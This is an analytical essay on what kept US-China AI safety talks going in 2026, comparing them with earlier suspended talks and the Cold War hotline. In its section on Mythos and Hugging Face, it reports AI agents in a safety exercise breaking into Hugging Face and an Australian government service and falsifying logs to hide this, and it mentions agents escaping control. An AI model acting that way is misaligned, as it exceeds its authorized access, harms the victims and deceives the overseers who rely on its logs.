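| Arms control talks, July 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | Senior diplomats | Biden and Xi had raised the subject in 2021 | No | China suspended them after one round |
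| AI talks, May 2024 to the end of 2025 | Chip controls, later tariffs as well | Diplomats and technical officials | Yes, from Biden and Xi in November 2023 | Yes, China raised them | No second meeting |
| AI talks, September to November 2026 | New chip controls, distillation, tariffs | The US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier | Yes, at three summits in 2026 | Not according to the Chinese summaries | The presidents discussed AI again in November, but nobody has confirmed a second round |

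Three days after Pelosi reached Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings, including regular talks on avoiding accidents at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and cross-border crime. The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts a year later.

The United States and China held one round of arms control talks, in November 2023, before Beijing suspended them. Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons four months after the suspension, while Chinese diplomats were still refusing to hold another round.

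The Geneva AI talks lapsed, with no second round in the remaining eight months of Biden's term. Trump then took office, and in spring 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other above 100%. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, the Chinese readout listed AI as a promising area for cooperation, but officials from the two countries did not hold AI talks for almost eleven more months.

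The 2026 talks have continued despite a new chip rule, but it is less clear whether they kept to their timetable. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round and also reported that the two sides had agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter. A December meeting would still meet those terms, although both governments had announced one for November.

Chip controls did not lead to a formal suspension in any of these cases. Washington tightened its controls in October 2023, and a month later Xi agreed with Biden to start AI talks. This may be because Beijing can respond to chip controls with export restrictions of its own, as it did in December 2024 when it banned sales of certain minerals to the United States. It may cut contacts over a visit to Taiwan because it has no equivalent response.

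### Keeping chips in other meetings

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May 2026 that discussing chips in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere" for AI talks, TAG24 reported. The Geneva talks fit his view, since China used them to press for an end to export controls and no second round followed. But in September 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry did not mention chips in its account of the New York talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen did not mention them either.

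These are public summaries, and Xi may well have complained about chips in private. Keeping chips off the agenda is not enough to prevent a suspension, because the military contacts and the arms control talks were both suspended even though neither dealt with chips.

The separation is also less complete than it looks. The Commerce Department says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule on data centres, so Bessent's department helped to shape the controls while he was preparing the AI dialogue. He can leave the controls out of a meeting, but his Chinese counterparts know his role. A China Daily editorial on 12 November supported the dialogue but said it was contradictory for Washington to call for cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

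This arrangement would end if Beijing refused to set a date for the next round until Washington eased an export control. Trump could also end it by offering China chips to save a trade deal.

### Presidents who keep meeting

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in Miami in December. Before each meeting, both have a reason to avoid a quarrel that would spoil it. When Trump was asked on 16 November about divisions among his officials over how hard to press Beijing, he answered, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." According to Head Topics, American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits.

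Beijing also seems to value the meetings. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that nothing could replace the guidance heads of state give the relationship. William Yang of the International Crisis Group took this as a message to American foreign policy circles about the benefits of the past year's diplomacy. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, thinks Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. If he is right, China would lose some protection from those voices by walking out of talks that Trump supports.

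The strongest evidence for this explanation is China's response to American arms sales to Taiwan. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales worth about $11 billion. China imposed sanctions on American defence companies and held large military exercises, but preparations for Trump's visit to Beijing continued. Arms sales had been enough to end the arms control talks in July 2024, when no visit was planned.

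Presidential support was not enough to keep the Geneva talks going. Biden and Xi agreed to hold them, but when the two met again a year after that agreement, there had been no second round. The American and Chinese presidents' 2025 meeting in South Korea did not quickly lead to one either. If leaders' meetings help, they may have to be frequent, and they were frequent only in 2026.

Some Chinese observers expected Trump's interest to be temporary. In July, Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, called the approach to China a tactic for the midterm elections and predicted that Washington would return more openly to containment afterwards (Asia Times). The chip rule came out less than two weeks after the vote, as he might have expected. But Trump also travelled to Shenzhen. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei thought Trump had more reason to go because his party had lost, saying that he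 "desperately needed a win" and that Xi gave him a stage.

The most obvious threat to the talks would be the cancellation of Trump and Xi's meeting in Miami. Even if the meeting goes well, the next regular summits that both could attend, in Vietnam and Britain, are not until later in 2027. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which implies that the arrangement may not last once either man leaves power.

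### A shared fear of criminals and terrorists

In May, Bessent said the planned AI "protocol" was meant above all to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (groups such as criminals and terrorists). After the September talks, he again named them as a main risk, along with AI agents that escape control. The two governments can discuss the threat from non-state actors without accusing each other, which makes it a convenient subject for rivals.

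However, a shared enemy did not protect earlier cooperation. Drug traffickers and other criminals are also non-state actors, yet China suspended its work with the United States against them in August 2022. Washington badly wanted help with fentanyl, a synthetic drug that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. When one side cares more about a subject, the other can withhold cooperation to put pressure on it. Beijing could do the same with AI safety if it decided that the Americans were more afraid.

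The idea of a common enemy is also weaker than it was in May. Bessent said after Shenzhen that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, which he called dangerous. He thought the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Anyone can download some Chinese models, so an attack that uses one may have nothing to do with the Chinese government. But if hackers used one to shut down American hospitals, many people in Washington would blame China, and more so if the hackers turned out to have worked for its security services.

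### Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face

Two events made the dangers of AI more concrete in 2026. In spring, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because hackers could have exploited it. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

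The timing makes Mythos a likelier reason for the talks than the break-in. Anthropic's decision was already news when Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and Reuters reported the plan for September talks the next day. The two governments must have been preparing the talks before they knew who was responsible.

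The break-in may still have influenced what they agreed. By September Bessent was listing runaway agents among the risks to discuss, and the two sides agreed to set up an incident channel. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel.

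Research in China had also changed since the Geneva talks. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's, Singer reports. Chinese experts could therefore recognize the danger in Mythos from their own work, without relying on American warnings. This change is less dramatic than an attack by hundreds of agents but may last longer.

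Alarming events can also end contacts. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the Chinese balloon of February 2023. The balloon was much less dangerous than an AI agent inside a hospital network, but it was Chinese and over American territory. The victims of OpenAI's agents included an American company and an Australian government service, so Beijing had nothing to retaliate for. Bessent also openly blamed OpenAI's management, which made it easier to treat the episode as a company's failure. An American agent inside a Chinese power grid would be a much harder test for the talks, especially if Beijing first heard about it from its own engineers.

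### Washington's belief that it leads

Bessent said in May that the United States could hold AI talks because it was ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly argued in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions. A president who thinks his country is ahead can deny that he is negotiating from weakness. Trump still seemed confident after Shenzhen, when he said that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

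This could explain why Trump is willing to talk, but not why talks stop. China decided on both suspensions, and American confidence gave it no reason to keep talking. Biden's officials also believed that the United States was ahead in 2024, but their AI talks still lapsed.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, says the size of the American lead in AI also complicates cooperation, because China is close enough to think it can catch up.

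A Chinese model that clearly beat the best American ones would remove Bessent's stated reason for holding the talks. Washington might then leave them to concentrate on the race, or it might want limits more urgently because it could no longer count on winning. Trump's comment that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests it would leave. But a government that expects to fall behind has more to gain from rules that also bind the leader.

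### An agenda that costs little

The talks have so far mainly covered warnings and testing methods, which require little of either government. Chan expects no grand bargain or arms control treaty on AI in the foreseeable future. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. On their view, the talks continue because neither government has asked the other for much.

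The military contacts of 2022 are a strong counterexample to the idea that a modest agenda keeps talks going. Meetings about avoiding collisions at sea have a narrow subject and cost almost nothing, but they were among the first things that China cancelled. A government that wants to show anger without hurting itself will look for something it can easily give up. A modest agenda gives opponents little to attack, but it also means that neither side loses much by leaving.

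The 2026 agenda also may not be narrower than the one in Geneva. Sun expected the subjects to be broader than in 2024, including, for example, the effect of AI on youth employment. A broad agenda can require little of the two sides if they only compare experiences. For this explanation, how much the talks require probably matters more than how many subjects they cover.

Triolo points out that for the planned incident channel to work, each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. American companies might resist, and Trump dislikes regulation. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A company that feared its report could reach a Chinese competitor through Beijing would have good reason to report as little as possible.

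### What four cases can show

The next table shows which conditions were present in each case. Some of the entries are judgments, particularly about fear and cost.

| Condition | Military contacts, 2022 | Arms control, 2024 | AI talks, 2024–2025 | AI talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips kept to other meetings | Yes | Yes | No | Apparently |
| Frequent leaders' meetings | No | No | No | Yes |
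| Fear of non-state actors as a main subject | No | No | Not prominent | Yes |
| Alarming AI events | No | No | No comparable ones | Yes |
| American belief in an AI lead | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap agenda | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

A condition that was present when talks stopped cannot be enough on its own to keep them going. That rules out an undemanding agenda, the separation of chips and Americans' belief that they are ahead as complete explanations, though any of them could still help. Frequent leaders' meetings, fear of non-state actors and alarming AI events were missing or weak in the three failures and present in 2026. Because they appeared together, the table cannot show which mattered or whether the talks needed all three. The table also covers only four cases, while six conditions that can each be present or absent allow 64 combinations.

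In 2026 the AI talks also became part of the trade consultations, which both governments need for economic reasons. The AI talks may therefore have continued mainly because the same negotiators handle both. This explanation fits the cases as well as any of the other six. If it is right, the end of the trade truce would endanger the AI talks more than another chip rule would.

The 2026 talks were also only about eleven weeks old in early December 2026. In late August 2024, more than three months after the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese officials were still planning a second round, which never took place.

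## Does this willingness justify expecting talks to continue?

The argument that today's goodwill is a reason to expect more AI safety talks between Washington and Beijing has roughly four premises.

1. Majorities approve of the talks.
2. Governments respond to that approval, or at least voters do not punish them for talking.
3. Both governments have lasting reasons to talk.
4. Talks reduce risk in ways that nothing cheaper would.

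The conclusion is that present willingness is a basis for continued engagement. "Basis" here can mean a reason to predict that the talks will continue or a reason to want them to. These are different, because governments sometimes continue useless talks for years and abandon useful ones. The premises about opinion and motives support the prediction that talks will continue, while the premise about risk mostly supports wanting them to.

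### Do majorities approve?

American approval of cooperation ranges from 51% to 85% depending on the alternative pollsters offer. Nobody has asked the American or Chinese public about the dialogue itself, so a sceptic can fairly say that the premise of public support is untested in both countries.

However, the argument needs only that no majority objects to talks. Even in the least favourable American poll, about half of voters accepted coordination with other countries, and telling China about an accident would not restrict what the United States could do. In China, only 15% of respondents wanted their government mainly to limit American power. This weaker premise probably holds in both countries, though the Chinese evidence is indirect.

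### Two negotiations at once

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) proposed a theory of how approval might affect a negotiation. He described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreign counterparts and with people at home who can block the resulting agreement. A government's win-set contains all the agreements that would get enough support at home in a simple vote for or against. Two governments can reach only agreements that are in both their win-sets.

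Putnam's idea of a vote includes any process, formal or informal, in which people at home must endorse an agreement or carry it out. A ministry that delays carrying out an agreement can therefore defeat it as surely as a senate can. Such vetoes exist outside democracies too. Chinese negotiators presumably have to satisfy party leaders, ministries, the security services and large companies more than the public.

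Imagine a scale of possible agreements. At 0 the two governments share nothing, and at 10 each lets the other's inspectors into its AI laboratories. Suppose that Washington could get anything up to 4 accepted at home, and Beijing anything up to 3. The most ambitious agreement they can reach is the lower of the two limits:

min(4, 3) = 3.

Now suppose a campaign wins over so many Americans that Washington could accept 7. The result is

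min(7, 3) = 3.

The extra American support has not improved the best possible agreement, because Beijing's limit still constrains it. If Beijing's limit rose to 6 instead, the best possible agreement would improve to 4, and persuading more Americans would help only after that.

Win-sets can also have a lower limit. If senators refused any deal without serious checks on Chinese laboratories, Washington might be unable to accept anything below 4. Beijing would still accept nothing above 3, so no agreement would be possible, even if large majorities in both countries told pollsters they favoured cooperation.

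According to Putnam, a win-set is smaller when people at home lose little from having no agreement. He thought this was true of most Americans, whose country is relatively self-sufficient. An alarming event can enlarge the win-set by making it look dangerous to have no agreement. This explanation fits the spring of 2026 better than public pressure does. Polls had shown since at least December 2025 that most American voters wanted caution on AI. Yet in May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, which quotes him, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had by then prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

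Public support for cooperation can also weaken a negotiator. Putnam notes that a leader with a small win-set can refuse a demand by saying that he would never get it accepted at home. An American official refusing a Chinese request for chips can point to Congress, but a poll showing strong support for cooperation makes that excuse slightly less convincing. Chinese diplomats can use the excuse less easily because foreigners assume that Xi can get a deal accepted at home.

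Negotiators may also promise more than they can deliver. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from cheating. Washington might sincerely promise to warn Beijing of serious incidents, then fail to do so because an American company did not report one. Chinese officials who found out would have trouble telling whether Washington had broken its promise deliberately.

*The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) challenges Putnam's theory with archival evidence from talks about ending the Vietnam War. Putnam's win-set, the range of agreements that would win approval at home, is best used to identify who could block an agreement. It is a poor guide to what a particular president will want, because Putnam starts by assuming a negotiator with no policy preferences of his own.

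### How far opinion follows leaders

If the public took its views on foreign policy from politicians, its approval of the talks would mostly reflect leaders' decision to hold them. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argued something similar in *In Time of War* (2009), finding that Americans judge wars largely by what politicians of their own party say about them, and much less by events such as casualties. Support is broad when the parties' leaders agree and splits along party lines when they don't. The jump in friendly Chinese answers after the tariff deal of May 2025 looks like a similar effect, although some respondents may only have changed what they dared to say.

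*A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff, 2017) reported that people take cues from their peers as well as from politicians, and have general attitudes of their own, such as support for or opposition to the use of force. But few people have a settled attitude to AI incident channels, so politicians' cues probably have more influence on this subject.

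It also matters who the politician is. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. In their survey experiments, Americans had more confidence in an approach to an enemy when a hawkish president made it, and this advantage lasted even if the approach failed. Trump has imposed higher tariffs on China than any recent president, so he probably has this advantage, but a successor with a softer reputation might not.

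Voters also give foreign policy little weight. In exit polls for the 2024 presidential election, about 4% chose it from five issues as the one that mattered most to them. AI talks with China are a small part of foreign policy, so a president would gain few votes from them and lose few unless an opponent tied them to something voters care about more, such as jobs or a Chinese cyberattack.

The midterm elections of November 2026 are a weak test of whether voters object to talks with China. Trump's party lost ground after he met Xi twice that year, but nothing suggests that voters were punishing him for talking. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. In Shenzhen, Trump wanted more farm exports to offer American voters. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that a farm trade deal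 could help Trump politically in agricultural states and would be easier to reach than one on AI.

Governments do not appear to respond much to public approval of AI talks. Voters have not punished leaders for talking so far, but that could change quickly if Democrats or Trump's rivals in his own party decided to make an issue of the talks.

### When words carry information

Both governments say they want to prevent disasters. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and it binds nobody. Such a statement can still be informative, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that it can convey more when the speaker's and listener's interests are more closely aligned. Two drivers who want to avoid a collision can believe each other's indicators, but a seller who praises his used car is harder to believe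 because he would praise a bad one too.

A notice about an AI incident can be of either kind. Suppose a Chinese power company finds a program from an American laboratory in its network, and Washington tells Beijing that this was an accident. Before the notice, Chinese officials think there is an 80% chance that it was an accident rather than a deliberate intrusion. Washington would want Beijing to stay calm in either case, so it would send the same notice. The officials therefore learn nothing about Washington's intentions and still put the chance of an accident at 80%.

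Now suppose that Washington also names the laboratory, hands over the program's activity logs and explains how to block it. After a real accident, this would be embarrassing but bearable. After a deliberate intrusion, it would expose the tools of American spies, so suppose that Washington would do it in only one such case in ten. Once the logs arrive, the chance of an accident is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.98.

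The logs are convincing because sending them would hurt a dishonest government more than an honest one. A sacrifice that hurt both kinds of government equally would show only that Washington badly wanted Beijing to believe it.

A notice without supporting evidence can still be useful when both governments want the same response. If a model had escaped and was attacking hospitals in both countries, the US government would have no reason to lie about where the model was heading.

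A real case comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. Moscow, which backed Egypt and Syria, could have thought the United States was intervening in the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline between their capitals to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what had happened and where the aircraft were going. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson calls this "a very successful use of the hot line". Sending the message took Johnson almost no effort, but Soviet forces could soon see whether the aircraft attacked anyone, and if he had lied, Kosygin would have had no reason to believe his next message.

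Two days earlier, Johnson had used the hotline to deny that American carrier aircraft had taken part in attacks on Egypt (Johnson, in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*). Because a guilty president would also have denied it, the denial was useful only to the extent that Moscow could check it. A Chinese official would usually find it harder to check a denial about a cyberattack, because observers can't follow a program as they can an aircraft carrier.

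Most expressions of goodwill between Washington and Beijing in 2026 required little sacrifice. Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Head Topics. But he would have had the same reason to go if he wanted only relief from chip controls. China gave up more when it extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports, because it held back a means of pressure after Washington had tightened its chip rules. Even the extension is better evidence that Beijing values the trade truce than that it fears runaway AI.

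### Are the reasons lasting?

The American and Chinese governments each suspect the other of using safety to gain an advantage. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". China's suspicion is easy to understand, because the United States leads in AI, has restricted China's access to chips, and now proposes to discuss restraint.

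Chen Xia, the columnist who predicted that Washington's interest would fade after the midterms, also told Asia Times that the Americans want to push through global AI rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. He expected the September talks to produce only "toothless" clauses on managing risk. The meeting did end with little that binds anyone, but his two complaints are hard to reconcile, because toothless clauses couldn't hold other countries at a disadvantage.

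Americans fear the reverse. They recall China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration, after which many in Washington concluded that American companies had lost out. Daniel Remler led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks. In the article that quotes Sullivan, he doubts that China has ever been as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claimed. If Beijing can present itself as the weaker party, it can ask for concessions. Some people at Anthropic, which supports diplomacy, also worry that China could use talks to entangle American companies just as those companies pull ahead.

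Talks can survive these suspicions because they don't require trust, only that each side expects to be better off by attending. Two governments can exchange warnings for entirely selfish reasons, as rival shipping companies share news of icebergs. Whether talks continue depends on how long those reasons last. Hopes of relief from chip restrictions last until Washington makes clear that there will be none, and an election campaign ends on a fixed date. The danger that a criminal or a runaway program will use one country's model against the other has no such end, and it grows as models improve.

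Sullivan's account suggests that Beijing now takes this danger more seriously. He thinks Xi believed in 2023 that cooperation was needed but saw it as a long-term matter, and that China's "level of urgency" has risen since. In November, Bessent gave a similarly unsentimental reason for talking when he warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The premise therefore holds for warnings and for sharing information about criminals, but there is little sign that either government has a lasting reason to accept limits on its own best models.

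### What the Cold War hotline did

Defenders say the talks keep accidents from being misread and establish contacts for use in a crisis. The precedent they cite most often is the Cold War hotline, though its record is more mixed than its reputation suggests.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had to give his telegrams to a messenger from the telegraph company, according to an article in Lawfare. Diplomats had suggested a direct line as early as 1958, without success. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the United States proposed one in December 1962, the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, only eight months after the crisis, and teleprinters began operating on 30 August.

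The line then carried no substantive message for almost four years. The first came from Kosygin at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and he and Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days. Miller finds both reassurance and friction in Johnson's messages. On 10 June, Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about Israel halting its attacks in Syria was untrue. He then threatened military action, and Johnson ordered the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller judges that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment.

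Later leaders also used the Moscow–Washington hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger did so during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, and President Jimmy Carter sent what he called his toughest message after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Simon and Simon's *The Soviet use of the Moscow–Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017) concludes that the line is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis and loses much of its value if ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up. An AI incident channel could have the same weakness, because a warning that arrives in a minute achieves little if officials need two days to agree on a response.

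Miller nevertheless considers the hotline worth having as insurance. Both governments kept and modernized it through every later dispute, which suggests that they agreed, although inertia may also explain why they kept it. Founders Pledge's *Call Me Maybe*, a review by an organization that advises donors, finds little empirical evidence on whether hotlines work. Such evidence is hard to gather because wars that didn't happen leave few traces, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 1967 without the line.

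### Why Beijing often doesn't answer

The American experience with China has been worse. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists the links the two countries have set up since 1998, including a presidential telephone line, a defence line and a cybercrime hotline. China's leader Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Neither the American defence secretary nor his top general could reach his counterpart during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

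Freeman and McFarland explain that many Chinese strategists see crisis lines as seatbelts for speeders, because Americans may patrol closer to China's coast if they know a phone call can calm things down. Rinaldi (2024), in *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, also finds fears among Chinese defence scholars that such lines embolden an adversary. China's hierarchy also causes delay, because officials below the top do not want to speak to foreigners before their leaders have decided on a response. Geographical's *Why the US and China’s relationship is vital* cites a report that China has 48 hours to respond to an American request to talk, and may first ask how senior an official the Americans expect to speak to.

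The seatbelt argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a line defuses a share *r* of dangerous incidents, but makes people careless enough to raise their number by a share *e*. The line reduces danger only if

(1 + *e*)(1 − *r*) < 1.

If a hotline defuses one incident in ten, it does more harm than good once the carelessness it encourages increases the number of incidents by more than about 11%. That could well happen with naval patrols, because the government that orders the patrols can also use the hotline. It is less likely with AI accidents, since an engineer in San Francisco doesn't run a riskier test just because the Treasury can call Beijing. But the hotline could encourage more incidents if spies learned to pass off their operations as accidents, which is another reason for a notice to include evidence.

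China has also answered when it thought it might be in danger. In autumn 2020, General Mark Milley used the defence line to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to start a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, who had passed on China's concerns. Beijing would presumably see an uncontrolled AI agent in a Chinese power grid as more like the 2020 scare than the 2023 balloon dispute, when it had nothing to fear from not answering.

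### What critics say talks cost

Critics worry first that an administration preparing a summit may postpone measures that would annoy the other side, as Trump reportedly did with tougher chip limits before Shenzhen. Any security lost in the meantime counts against the diplomacy. But the rule on overseas data centres came out that same week, so the talks have not stopped Washington from acting. Trade and the summits also gave Trump stronger reasons to wait than the AI dialogue did.

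Talks can also reveal secrets, since each side hopes to learn about the other's progress. The danger depends on the subject. Defining "serious incident" reveals little, but discussing some testing methods could help an attacker. Singer wants the American government to work closely with AI companies, partly so that officials don't give away something without realizing its value. He adds that the companies have interests of their own.

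The objection that Beijing will demand chips in return for promises is harder to answer. Chips stay useful for years and cannot easily be taken back, but a promise to test models carefully gives little assurance unless outsiders can check it. Singer notes that the Biden administration rejected such a deal in 2024. The objection is a reason to refuse that kind of deal, but not to avoid talks in which neither side trades anything.

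### Would something cheaper do?

The premise that no easier measure would reduce the same risks is too strong as it stands. The two countries already have several emergency lines, and *Lawfare* suggests that an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on them could make a new line unnecessary. Companies can publish what went wrong, as OpenAI did after its model entered the Australian service. Better cyber defences protect hospitals whether or not Beijing answers a call.

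These alternatives would not give the two governments agreed definitions. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, routinely share information, set up procedures for notices, and review incidents afterwards. An existing communication line could carry the notices, but agreeing on definitions and reviewing incidents require people to meet. Unofficial experts could prepare that work but could not commit their governments to it.

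Godek and Elmgren use as their model the talks on avoiding accidents at sea that the American and Chinese armed forces began in 1998. They argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But China cancelled these talks in August 2022, so the precedent supports a more cautious claim, that narrow talks can survive long periods of poor relations and resume after a break.

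Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes an AI channel that is voluntary, limited to technical information and used regularly outside emergencies. This design is easier to accept because it requires little of either side, but it also lets each government stay silent about its most embarrassing failures. Freeman and McFarland relay a suggestion for a text-only line that lets the receiver acknowledge a message without replying. This would suit a Chinese duty officer who may not have the authority to speak for his government, as well as the many AI incidents in which technical details matter more than a leader's tone of voice.

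The premise holds only in part. Simpler arrangements cannot fully replace some official contact, mainly for agreeing on terms before an emergency. A few specialists meeting regularly could do most of this work, so the argument for a dialogue between a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier has to rest on their power to make ministries cooperate.

### A weaker conclusion

Present willingness does not show that the talks will continue without a break. Public approval allows them but does little to drive them, and the leaders' strongest reasons for meeting in 2026 were about trade. The past conduct of the American and Chinese governments is a safer basis for prediction. Freeman and McFarland describe a pattern in which China suspends contacts during a crisis and later returns to negotiate about communications. Talks on the presidential hotline followed the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996,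 and the two governments set up a working group on crisis communications in 2020, the same year they closed each other's consulates in Houston and Chengdu.

The AI talks will therefore probably stop at some point and probably resume. This prediction depends on both governments continuing to see each other's accidents as dangerous, not on friendship or polls. Agreed definitions and a tested text line would remain useful during a suspension, but a relationship between two presidents might not.

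The most encouraging precedent may be the regular talks that American and Chinese diplomats held from the 1950s until Kissinger's visit in 1971, even though their governments did not recognize each other. Freeman and McFarland report that the meetings may often have been little more than structured shouting matches, but credit them with reducing the risk of war at several decisive moments.
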